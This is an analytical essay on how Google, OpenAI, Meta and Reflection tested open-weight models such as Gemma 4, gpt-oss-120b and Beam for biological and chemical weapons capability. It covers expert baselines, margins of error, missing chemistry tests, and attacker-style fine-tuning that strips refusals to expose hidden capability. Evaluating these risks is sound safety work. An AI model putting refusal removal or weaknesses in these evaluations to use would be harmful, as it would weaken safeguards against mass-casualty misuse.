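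Google also states in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* that the models undergo "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models" and that it upheld the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for testing and managing dangerous abilities. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, those evaluations included the multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Outside specialists also posed as attackers, used the model to build a plan and had it graded for feasibility. They found that the model gave accurate information but described the steps too broadly to enable an attack. If Google ran the same evaluations on Gemma 4, it has results that would answer the question but left them out of both documents.

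Google may instead have relied on the reasoning it gave for Gemma 3, that tests of a more capable model cover a less capable one. That is sensible if the stronger model is harmless on its own, but not if it is acceptable partly because of controls that Google gives up when it releases weights. Retraining weakens the reasoning further, and The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the 31-billion-parameter model as a foundation for fine-tuning.

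It would be surprising if Google could still call the largest Gemma 4 model's knowledge low. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 64.7% on GPQA Diamond, about 20 points less than Gemma 4 31B. When Google assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro on biological, radiological and nuclear questions, it noted that users could already have got many of the same concepts from Gemini 2.0, sometimes with a single prompt. The thinking mode makes the two GPQA scores hard to compare exactly, and skill in general science is an imperfect guide to hazardous knowledge. But "low" was believable for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 because they were weak in general science, and the larger Gemma 4 models are not. Even the smallest Gemma 4 model, which Google designed to run on devices such as phones, scored 43.4%, slightly more than Gemma 3 27B.

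## "Did not reach High capability": the gpt-oss tests and their human baselines

OpenAI published much more about its tests than Google did. The model card for gpt-oss describes five sets of biology questions, explains who wrote them and gives specialists' scores on four. A companion paper gives a rough figure for the fifth. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability" depends heavily on how the model compared with those specialists. The model beat at least one human score on three of the tests and none on the other two.

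### What High means and who decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* defines High as capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In biology the standard is meaningful help for novices with known threats, so a model that helped only trained virologists or could only suggest new pathogens would not meet it. The definition doesn't put a number on "meaningful", so it leaves a lot to judgement.

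No question set can show directly whether a model meets such a definition. OpenAI therefore uses "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached High. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evidence. OpenAI reports that the group reviewed the tests of the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b and concluded that the model had not reached High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The model card does not include the group's reasoning. In the companion paper, OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic process" in which it also considers threat models (assumptions about who might attack and how) and the safeguards available.

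METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed to count as High. OpenAI eventually replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", which implies that it set them before it saw the results. It did not share the thresholds, its reasoning for them or how it had registered them.

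An outsider can therefore check whether gpt-oss beat a particular baseline, but not whether the results as a whole should have counted as High. METR suggested that OpenAI could show its thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve its account, although METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

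### The five tests

OpenAI concentrated on the larger of the two models. Before the main tests, it trained the model to stop refusing and to do better at biology and web browsing.

The long-form questions, which OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, come closest to a request for help with an attack. A version of o1-preview without the usual safety measures marked the answers. OpenAI adjusted the rubric and the marking model in response to comments from one biosecurity expert. This makes the marking consistent with that expert's judgement, but readers can't tell how much a second expert would have disagreed.

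The released gpt-oss scored about zero on this test because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals, the model seemed able to put together information on all five stages, as did every other model in the comparison. The companion paper gives an approximate expert baseline of 20%, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss exceeded. The baseline may be that low because the rubrics give credit for more detail than a specialist would write down, or because the questions extend well beyond any one specialist's field. In either case, a model could beat the baseline by being thorough and broad, without being better at virology than a virologist.

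SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, supplied the second test. The test has 350 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and some questions depend on images. SecureBio had not published the questions, so a model could not have learned the answers from public web pages. The average human score was 40%. Every model scored higher, and OpenAI's o3, a closed reasoning model released earlier in 2025, scored highest. Because gpt-oss cannot process images, OpenAI also ran a text-only version. In the companion paper, OpenAI used a later edition, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which experts average 22%.

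ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the third test, began as a multiple-choice set from the research organization FutureHouse. OpenAI took 108 of the questions and removed the answer options, which made the test harder and closer to troubleshooting a failed experiment in a laboratory. A version of GPT-4o marked the short answers. The original procedures are public, so a model with web access might look up the correct version. To prevent this, OpenAI blocked certain websites, ran a classifier over the models' browsing to flag possible cheating, and had people review each flagged case.

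On ProtocolQA, all the models scored below both human baselines, the 42% median and the 54% consensus. OpenAI confirmed that gpt-oss never refused a question, so its low score reflects a lack of ability, at least under the test conditions. We cannot conclude the same from the released model's zero on the long-form questions.

OpenAI intended the multiple-choice questions in the fourth test, on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, to be obscure to anyone outside the field. To answer the tacit-knowledge questions, a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. The troubleshooting questions have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. OpenAI has never published the questions. The 80th-percentile expert scored 63%, and the experts' consensus scored 80%. Every model scored between the two.

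That result is surprising because the test covers knowledge that people seldom write down. Perhaps more of it exists in writing than the question writers supposed, and the models found it in their training data or on the web. That would weaken the common assumption that a model trained on text must be poor at tacit knowledge. Or perhaps the models could rule out wrong answer options by reasoning, without the experience that the question was meant to require, which would make the score less alarming. OpenAI does not report a version of this test without answer options, which could help show which explanation is right.

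OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, a new test, after outside reviewers asked for further checks on ProtocolQA. It chose the 52 procedures from more than 100 submissions after other specialists had checked them. The questions concern realistic mistakes, such as preparing a tissue sample improperly. Twelve other scientists with doctorates then answered one of the three questions on each procedure. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, and ran the models on the same 52 questions. All the models scored below the threshold. In its descriptions of the test, OpenAI does not say who or what marked the answers.

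### Which experts a model has to beat

The human scores in these tests are of several different kinds.

| Test | Human score | What the score represents | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | About 20% | Approximate expert baseline | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% | Average | Above |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 42% | Median expert | Below |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | Consensus or 80th percentile (OpenAI gives both) | Below |
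| Tacit knowledge | 63% | 80th-percentile expert | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Consensus | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th-percentile expert | Below |

The conclusion about tacit knowledge depends on which human baseline the reader chooses. If a model scored 70%, to use an invented figure, its developer could truthfully write that it outperformed about four in five specialists, which sounds like a warning, or that it fell short of the expert baseline, which sounds reassuring.

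The choice of baseline also affects how close o3 looks to High. METR counted o3 as above the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. That count predates TroubleshootingBench and holds only if the baseline for tacit knowledge is 63%. With the 80% baseline, o3 would have exceeded the expert baselines on two of the four tests.

A consensus usually scores higher than the people who form it because they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three bakers answer the same three multiple-choice questions about bread, and each gets a different question wrong. Each baker scores 67%. But on each question, two of the three are right, so the group scores 100% if its answer is the most popular one.

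On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI defined the consensus as the answer that experts chose most often. If 11 people each have an independent 60% chance of answering a question correctly, a majority of them will be right about 75% of the time. The gain is smaller for real specialists because they make some of the same mistakes, but it's still quite possible that no single expert in the group scored 80%.

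OpenAI also tried voting with models, by having many copies of a model answer the tacit-knowledge questions independently and taking the most popular answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that adding more copies did not raise the score. A likely reason is that copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, while specialists with different careers are less likely to do so. An attacker therefore could not easily use gpt-oss as a panel of specialists by asking it the same question repeatedly.

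For judging whether a model has reached High, the 63% baseline for individual experts is more relevant than the panel's 80% consensus score, and the models scored above 63%. A consensus score is a useful estimate of what a field knows collectively, and it helps identify questions whose official answers may be wrong. But the danger in OpenAI's definition is a beginner who gets help they would otherwise lack. One good specialist would help a beginner a great deal, and if a model can match that specialist, it makes little difference to the beginner that a panel would have done better.

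OpenAI's model card describes the upper baseline on ProtocolQA, 54%, as the consensus of the experts, while the companion paper describes it as the 80th-percentile expert's accuracy. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The paper's description may be the better one, since short written answers rarely match closely enough to count votes. About four of the 19 scientists scored at least 54% if it is the 80th percentile, but perhaps none did if it is a consensus.

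The discrepancy does not affect gpt-oss, which also scored below the 42% median. It would matter for a model that scored 50%, because it would be unclear whether that model fell four points short of the best few individuals or only of the group as a whole.

### How much 52 questions can show

TroubleshootingBench has the fewest scored questions of the tests whose size OpenAI gives. A different set of 52 questions, just as difficult on average, would have produced a somewhat different score, and the size of this sampling error is easy to estimate. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the 95% margin is approximately:

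*margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)*

Putting in the threshold score and the number of questions gives:

*margin = 1.96 × √(0.364 × 0.636 / 52) ≈ 0.13*

A score of 36% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 49%. The margin is about 9 points for ProtocolQA and 5 for the virology questions, if the scores are near the human baselines.

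Each question on TroubleshootingBench is worth almost two points. A model with 16 right answers would score 31% and miss the threshold by three questions, which is well within the margin of error. The whole interval would fall below 36.4% only if a model got 12 or fewer right. Averaging many runs would reduce the effect of luck on individual answers, but not the uncertainty from having only 52 questions.

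The threshold is also uncertain. With 12 people, the 80th percentile falls near the third-highest score, so one or two unusually strong or weak participants could move it by several points. But the people and the models answered the same questions, and a hard set would probably have been hard for both. The comparison between them is therefore somewhat more reliable than the margin of error on either score suggests.

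OpenAI acknowledges the problem in the companion paper, which reports confidence intervals and cautions that some are several percentage points wide. The paper also says the models fall "far short of expert humans" at debugging protocols, and a gap that large is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. ProtocolQA, which has twice as many questions, gives a similar result. The finding that gpt-oss troubleshoots less well than strong specialists is therefore fairly secure, although a small gap on TroubleshootingBench alone would be weak evidence.

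### From failed troubleshooting to "below High"

Three of the five tests could have supported a more worrying conclusion. OpenAI acknowledged that gpt-oss showed "notable strength" in answering written questions about biology and harm scenarios, but gave two reasons for caution about this. The model did not meet the indicative thresholds on complex protocol debugging, and it could not process images, which limits its use in laboratory work that depends on visual observation.

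The conclusion depends mostly on the first reason. Experiments often fail, and a beginner who cannot find the fault cannot continue, however much background information they have. On this account, a model that is poor at troubleshooting cannot enable a novice to create a threat from a description of it. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was worse at troubleshooting than the experts, so OpenAI could conclude that it was below High despite its other scores.

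The image limit is a weaker reason because users can partly work around it by describing a result in words or asking another model to describe a photograph. Some detail would get lost, and a beginner might not know which details matter.

#### A dispute over ProtocolQA

Because the argument relies on troubleshooting, ProtocolQA was unusually influential. METR pointed out that if o3 had already exceeded the experts on the other three tests, performance on this one might decide whether a later model counted as High. METR asked for more checks, and also reports that an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI fixed the problem and ran all the models again, which made the results more reassuring.

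One outside reviewer, whom OpenAI does not name, went further and made a high-urgency recommendation to remove ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that the test provided "a unique safety signal" and that removing it would leave a major gap. It added that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for the release.

Both sides had a point about ProtocolQA. It asks about egregious mistakes in well-known procedures, which are only some of the things that go wrong in a laboratory, so a model that scores low might still help with other failures. If OpenAI requires a model to pass this imperfect test before calling it dangerous, it can miss a danger that other tests reveal. But without ProtocolQA, OpenAI would have had no open-ended troubleshooting test until it built TroubleshootingBench. The new test draws its questions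 from a different source and led to the same conclusion, so the result is less likely to be due to some peculiarity of ProtocolQA.

OpenAI said it had responded to its reviewers by clarifying its criteria and keeping ProtocolQA as a "required component" of the assessment. METR still thought the published criteria were unclear. "Required" could mean that OpenAI must run the test, or that a model must beat the experts on it to reach High, however well it does on other tests.

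#### Better than an expert, or better than a beginner alone?

The definition of High compares a beginner who has the model with the same beginner without it, but the tests compare the model with specialists. A model can perform much worse than specialists and still much better than a beginner, a caveat that also applies to Gemma's "low" knowledge.

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of troubleshooting questions, below OpenAI's 36.4% threshold, and a beginner alone solves 5% (both scores are invented). Whether the model meaningfully helped the beginner would depend on how well the beginner could describe the failure and recognize a good suggestion. OpenAI does not report how beginners score on either troubleshooting test, so readers can't compare their scores with the model's.

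The TroubleshootingBench threshold is the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, so most of the 12 specialists did not reach it either. Missing it does not show that a scientist with a doctorate and laboratory experience would be no help to a beginner. A model could also fall below the threshold and still do better than the typical specialist, but readers cannot check this because OpenAI's description of the test gives no median for the human group.

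A single score also leaves out persistence. If a project ran into four independent problems, and a specialist at the threshold had one attempt at each, the chance of solving all four would be:

*0.364⁴ ≈ 0.018, or about 2%*

For the model that solves 30%, the chance would be a little under 1%. Yet specialists regularly finish experiments, mostly because they try something else when the first idea fails, and a person with a model can do the same. The test measures whether the first answer is right, and a modest gap in first answers might shrink or grow over weeks of work.

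*Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, an online commentary on the release, raises a similar doubt about the conclusion. Its author thought OpenAI had run the tests reasonably well but did not accept that they ruled out High capability. The author put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect qualify as High at about 25%, and o3 at about 35%. These are personal estimates, not calculations, but they illustrate how a model that is probably below a threshold can still have a substantial chance of being above it. The author tentatively supported the release anyway.

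One reader replied that the benchmark scores overstated gpt-oss's ability, since it did worse on unusual or private tests and often made things up, and concluded that it posed almost no risk. The author called this plausible. If the reader is right, the model would be less useful than its strong scores on biology questions suggest, and OpenAI reached the correct verdict for a reason that its five tests do not fully capture.

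Other critics reject the premise that tacit knowledge is such a barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on this premise may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult practical work, though making an explosive is a different problem from working with a living pathogen. If they are right about biology, a model's success with written information matters more. Its failure at troubleshooting matters less, because a beginner may solve the practical problems without its help.

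The evidence for OpenAI's conclusion is therefore mixed. Even after training aimed specifically at finding errors in protocols, gpt-oss was not as good at this work as strong specialists, but that doesn't rule out meaningful help to a beginner. To reach its conclusion from this result, OpenAI needed a judgement about novices, which it did not publish.

### o3 below the line, ChatGPT agent above it

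OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss should be below High because it had already judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did no better than o3. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that gpt-oss scored worse than o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except tacit knowledge, where it was one point ahead. In the model card, o3 leads on that test too. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one, which may explain the difference.

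The two models scored closer together in outside tests. SecureBio ran four further sets of biology questions, and the companion paper describes the fine-tuned gpt-oss as similar to o3 on average. SecureBio's broader assessment also included longer tasks and specialists probing the model by hand. According to the model card, that assessment found that gpt-oss remained below OpenAI's o3 models in reliability and depth. Both findings could be true, because a model can match another on short questions and still give less dependable help on longer tasks.

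The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as the verdict on o3. METR described o3 as close to the High threshold, and o3 also scored below the experts on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. If OpenAI put too much weight on troubleshooting when it judged gpt-oss, it may have made the same mistake with o3. The comparison therefore adds little independent support for the verdict on gpt-oss.

OpenAI used o3 as its closed-model comparison for gpt-oss. In July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for users, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. Had OpenAI also published ChatGPT agent's scores beside the others, readers could have seen how large a gap separated a model that OpenAI considered safe to release from one that needed extra protection.

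OpenAI can treat a model as High without having shown that it is dangerous. OpenAI said it was treating the reasoning version of GPT-5, also released in August 2025, as High even though it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It called this a precaution, as it had with ChatGPT agent, and switched on the associated safeguards.

OpenAI's rule for rating gpt-oss was less clear. It concluded that the model "did not reach" High, which sounds firmer than saying the evidence was not definitive. The difference from GPT-5 may simply reflect ability, since GPT-5 was a stronger model. But a precautionary High rating also had different consequences for the two models. OpenAI could take precautions with GPT-5 and still sell access to it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For gpt-oss, such a rating would have been a strong reason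 not to publish the weights.

By 2026, OpenAI normally classified its leading closed models as High. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept the High biological and chemical classification for GPT-5.5. In August 2026, OpenAI applied it to updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as it introduced them in ChatGPT, and treated both as High in cybersecurity too. The gpt-oss paper had already said that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models could reach High, and developers would need new ways to keep releasing them safely.

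## What the reports tested about chemistry

OpenAI rated gpt-oss on biological and chemical threats together, but all five tests behind that rating are about biology. Meta and Google DeepMind also drew joint conclusions about the two fields. Both included chemistry in their tests, but neither published a chemistry score.

Two reports on open-weight models include tests on WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the WMDP quiz. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 11 May, covers a 32-billion-parameter model for writing code. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the first open-weight model from the company Reflection.

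| Model | Chemical test | Biological tests | Published chemical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Chemical scenarios in a human uplift trial | Biological scenarios in the same trial | No significant uplift; no figures |
| Gemma 2 and 3 | Closed questions on chemical hazards | Multiple-choice questions | Knowledge "low"; no score |
| gpt-oss | None published | Five question sets | None |
| Code World Model | WMDP-Chem | Ten question sets | 64.6% |
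| Beam | WMDP-Chem | Seven automated tests and a 20-person trial | 62.4% |

The Llama 3 report has the most relevant chemical test in the table, because Meta's teams had to plan a whole chemical attack, including how to get the materials. But the lack of figures limits what readers can conclude from both the separate chemical result and the overall one.

### The chemical hazard questions behind Gemma

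Google DeepMind credits the chemical test it gave Gemma 3 to Macknight, Aung and Gomes, but its reference list cites a "Personal Communication", so readers have no paper to look up. Carnegie Mellon University describes work on language models in chemistry by Robert MacKnight and an assistant professor named Gomes, who are probably two of the three. Only the surnames support the match, because Google gives no first names or employer.

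Google's earlier test for *Gemini* is the best clue to what the method measures. It also used closed questions about chemical hazards, though Google doesn't say who developed them.

A harmless question of this sort might be whether nail-polish remover catches fire easily. Such facts are easy to find on warning labels and safety sheets, so it hardly matters to an attacker whether a model can supply them. Someone planning an attack would have different questions, about obtaining materials, making something from them and working out why an attempt failed. If Google's questions were mostly about hazards, a low score shows that Gemma was weak in basic chemistry. That is mildly reassuring, since a model that can't identify flammable solvents probably can't answer harder chemistry questions either.

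Google also examined chemistry less closely than its three other domains. The specialists' review it describes for Gemini covered those three but left out chemistry. A year and a half later, Google said in *Gemini 2.5* that its internal evaluations still included no open-ended assessment of chemical information.

Google's internal chemistry tests of the more capable model also consisted of closed questions, which weakens its argument that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model covers a less capable one. Google also had outside testers evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in its Gemini models, so the gap in testing may be smaller than the internal tests suggest.

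### One verdict on gpt-oss for two fields

OpenAI's High level covers biological *or* chemical threats, so strong biology results could be enough to put a model there. Weak biology results alone can't rule out High, because the model might still qualify through chemistry. OpenAI's advisory group may have seen evidence about chemical capability, but OpenAI published none in its table of tests.

OpenAI reports that it gave a version of gpt-oss extra training to imitate one an attacker might make. The training data included chemistry, but OpenAI tested this version with biology questions. None of the five tests would have directly measured any improvement in chemistry.

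Meta later tested gpt-oss-120b on chemistry as a comparison for its own model. The downloadable version scored 73.3% on WMDP-Chem, which corresponds to knowing 64% of the answers after the correction for guessing used earlier for Gemma. Refusals barely affected the score, since the model declined only 1.7% of the questions, or about seven.

Meta had released Llama 4 without stating a chemical result. In the same comparison, Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models in that generation, scored 76.5%, or 69% after the correction.

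### What WMDP-Chem measures

According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the 408 questions in WMDP-Chem cover the general properties of materials, how to obtain, make, purify, check and use them, and how to avoid detection. The questions concern both chemical weapons and explosives, so a single score combines the two.

According to Reflection, subject specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked them. The writers left out material they considered too sensitive to publish. The remaining questions cover knowledge that is either a prerequisite for the dangerous material or closely related to it.

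Because of that omission, the test cannot support Reflection's conclusion that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". Two models that knew the publishable material equally well would get the same score even if one of them also knew the sensitive material. Reflection also cites a relevant outside assessment, but gives no chemical result from it alongside this conclusion.

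Neither developer gives a score for human chemists. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists specialists' scores alongside the models' for virology, human pathogens and molecular biology, but not for WMDP-Chem. Reflection compares its chemistry scores only with the 25% expected from random guessing. Readers therefore can't tell whether a working chemist would score above or below 75%.

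The two developers also ran the quiz differently. Meta let each model write up to 65,536 tokens before answering. Reflection gave each model the question and its four options, followed by the word "Answer:", and checked which of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigned the highest probability of coming next. Giving the model no room to work out an answer probably lowers scores only slightly on questions of pure recall, but more on questions that need a calculation or several steps of reasoning.

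For its biology tests, Reflection used each model's highest reasoning effort, allowed about the same number of tokens as Meta and ran every automated test three times. The chemistry score may therefore understate what Beam can do in normal use. For the same reason, Beam's 62.4% and Code World Model's 64.6% are not comparable, although both come from the same 408 questions.

The models Reflection tested scored from 58.6% to 78.2%, or from 45% to 71% after correction for guessing, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 highest. Reflection describes Beam's ability on the test as "limited", but its corrected score was 50%, which suggests it could answer half the questions without guessing. "Limited" is fair as a comparison with GLM-5.3, but readers can infer little from it about how useful Beam's chemistry would be to a beginner.

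Reflection acknowledges that a higher score alone does not demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons. The quiz doesn't test whether a model would give harmful help in a conversation or combine its knowledge in a multi-step task. By the same reasoning, a lower score does not show that a model would be little help.

The 408 questions are enough to separate Beam from GLM-5.3, which are 16 points apart, because the margin of error is between 4 and 5 points. Another thousand questions of the same kind would make the score more precise but would still not show whether a model could help someone whose experiment had failed.

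### Can biology results stand in for chemistry?

Developers that test mostly biology but draw conclusions about chemistry are assuming that a model's ability in one field indicates its ability in the other. This assumption has some support, because reading a paper, planning steps in order and noticing a contradiction are useful in both fields. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, extends the concern about biological risk to chemistry by analogy when the threat is access to information.

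Readers can use Meta's comparison to check the assumption for four models. The last column gives their scores on BioLP-Bench, an open-ended test of whether a model can find the mistakes that would make a biology protocol fail.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 12.5% |
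| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% | 17.7% |

The models rank in the same order on the biology and chemistry quizzes, so a model's knowledge of biology is some guide to its knowledge of chemistry. Troubleshooting skill is a poor guide to chemical knowledge in this small comparison, since Llama 4 Maverick had the highest chemistry score but was well behind gpt-oss at finding mistakes in protocols. OpenAI relied mostly on troubleshooting to argue that gpt-oss was below High.

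*Beam Model Technical Report* shows the opposite mismatch. Beam had the highest score of 13 models on questions about human pathogens, at 61%, but was far behind the leaders in chemistry. Only one point separated the top five models on the pathogen questions, and Beam came eighth in general molecular biology. Even so, someone who had seen only the pathogen scores would have expected Beam to do better in chemistry.

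#### Biology as the greater concern

Developers also concentrate on biology because they consider it more dangerous than chemistry. Meta's framework describes two catastrophic outcomes involving chemical and biological weapons. One is the spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and the other is the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. Chemical weapons appear only in the first, and Meta says its tests focus on biological agents.

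If a developer can afford only a few tests, this is a good reason to spend most of the money on biology, but the biology tests won't provide any information about chemistry.

Meta called the two abilities it tested "capability domains in biology", then concluded that releasing Code World Model was unlikely to add to the risk of either outcome. Its only direct evidence for the chemical part of the first outcome was the WMDP-Chem score.

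#### Different obstacles

Biology and chemistry also present different practical obstacles. Biologists have to keep their material alive, but they can grow more of it from a small amount. Chemists don't have to keep anything alive, but they need more starting material to make more product.

*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* reports that controlling the supply of chemicals remains crucial as knowledge becomes easier to get. This is partly reassuring, because suppliers and regulators can maintain those controls whatever information a model can provide. But a model's failure to debug a biology protocol may have little to do with the main obstacle in chemistry. A test of chemical risk would need to measure whether the model helps people get round the controls on supply.

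The human trial that Amazon and Nemesys Insights ran in 2026 gives the most direct evidence that a model's help can differ between chemistry and biology. Specialists rated the same model's instruction far higher in chemistry than in biology, although the trial found no material uplift in either field. A developer that had graded only the biological instruction and assumed the chemical instruction was no better would have badly underestimated the chemical instruction.

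The argument that beginners lack practical skill may also be weaker in chemistry. The bomb-maker in Brent and McKelvey's example was doing chemistry, and WMDP-Chem covers explosives. The example suggests that developers should measure the practical barrier in chemistry before relying on it, though one case can't show how often beginners succeed.

Biology results can therefore give a rough idea of a model's chemical knowledge, but they cannot set an upper limit on how much it would help with chemistry.

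### What a chemical conclusion would need

A developer that wants to make a claim about chemistry could start by copying OpenAI's method for TroubleshootingBench. Practising chemists would write down harmless procedures they had used, introduce realistic mistakes and ask what caused each failure. For example, a question might describe a student who tries to grow sugar crystals but gets a cloudy syrup. Other chemists would answer the same questions to provide an expert baseline. Some beginners should answer them too, because OpenAI's definition of High is about novices.

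Testing troubleshooting alone would not be enough, because supply is also an important barrier. The developer would also need private, open-ended questions about the other stages, graded by chemists and people who understand supply controls. Graders should look for confident errors. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* warns that models may invent reactions or falsify safety protocols. A beginner who can't recognize such an error could waste weeks or get hurt, so a fluent answer may help less than it seems to.

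A human trial that reports chemical results separately would be the best evidence short of laboratory work, because even good answers do not show what people could do with them. Amazon's trial shows this is feasible.

A developer should state its chemical and biological conclusions separately. If it has to give one rating for both, it should base the rating on the more worrying field, and say so if it hasn't tested one of them. On the published evidence, OpenAI could have written that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology and that the company had not tested chemistry directly.

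Meta could improve the evidence on Llama 3 without running another test, by publishing the figures from its separate analysis of the chemical scenarios.

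## Whether the test was of the released model or of one an attacker could make

The released gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% on OpenAI's long-form questions only because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the specialists' baseline. A developer that tested only the released version could have published the 0% as a sign of safety, even though anyone who could remove the refusals would have had a much more capable model.

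### What a refusal hides

When a model refuses some questions, its score depends on how often it answers as well as on how often its answers are right:

*score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy when it answers*

Suppose a model refuses 60% of the questions and gets half of the others right. It scores 20%, but it would score 50% if it stopped refusing and the refused questions were as hard as the rest. A model that refuses every question scores zero, even if it could answer them all correctly.

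SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, ran into the same problem in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish testing its hacking ability. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. Refusals give a closed model some protection against misuse, because its users can't retrain it at will.

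In the biology tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the released gpt-oss refused often only on the long-form questions. Most of the other tests ask about ordinary laboratory work. The released model's score was therefore least informative on the questions closest to a real attack.

An attacker can also extend a model's abilities by training it on new material or connecting it to a search engine. Che and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that testing a model by its answers gives only a lower limit on its worst possible behaviour. A low score therefore shows only that this way of asking did not bring out the ability. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include the harm it could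 do after malicious fine-tuning.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a similar model from scratch. OpenAI acted as this attacker, using the training system behind its own reasoning models. It removed the model's refusals, added biology data and trained the model to use a web browser better, but did not release the modified model.

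The $1 million budget is large even compared with the cost of training the model. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, $1 million would buy 500,000 hours, or about a quarter of that. OpenAI left estimating the actual cost of such fine-tuning to future work.

It makes sense to assume a skilled attacker with these resources, even though OpenAI's High level is about help for beginners. A skilled team can alter a model once and publish the new weights, which beginners can then download. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

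### What the extra training changed

The fine-tuned model did substantially better than the released one on many biology tests. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing questions and to the browsing tool, so new biological skill would account for a smaller part.

A parallel experiment on hacking supports this explanation. The released gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either. In 74% of cases the fine-tuned model did not try to browse, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Its scores barely changed. OpenAI had not expected a dramatic general improvement in either field, because gpt-oss had already had extensive training of the same kind before release.

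Protocol troubleshooting remained below the expert baselines despite the extra training, and voting over repeated answers did not raise the tacit-knowledge score.

Testing the altered model makes OpenAI's conclusion considerably stronger, but it does not establish the model's maximum capability. In the model card, OpenAI says it designed the conditions to test "upper-bound capabilities", but in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* it concedes that it may have fallen short. Its training sets were fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and it gave the model only basic tools. It also did no further pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI acknowledges that many harmful abilities come from combining knowledge rather than from reasoning, so more pre-training might have raised the scores.

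### Taking biology out of the training data

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering hazardous biosecurity material out of its training data and cutting several biology datasets by about half.

To find out whether halving gpt-oss's biology data had worked, OpenAI compared it with o4-mini, a closed model that does about as well on general tests and kept its full biology data. OpenAI removed the refusals from both models in the same way, and gpt-oss showed no visible deficit in biology. OpenAI concluded that the cut had brought no easy gain in safety, and added that an attacker might also gain little from giving gpt-oss more biology text.

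That second conclusion is reasonable for the ordinary biology data OpenAI halved. It is weaker for the hazardous documents OpenAI filtered out, because it does not report that o4-mini had seen them. OpenAI lists putting them back among the untested steps.

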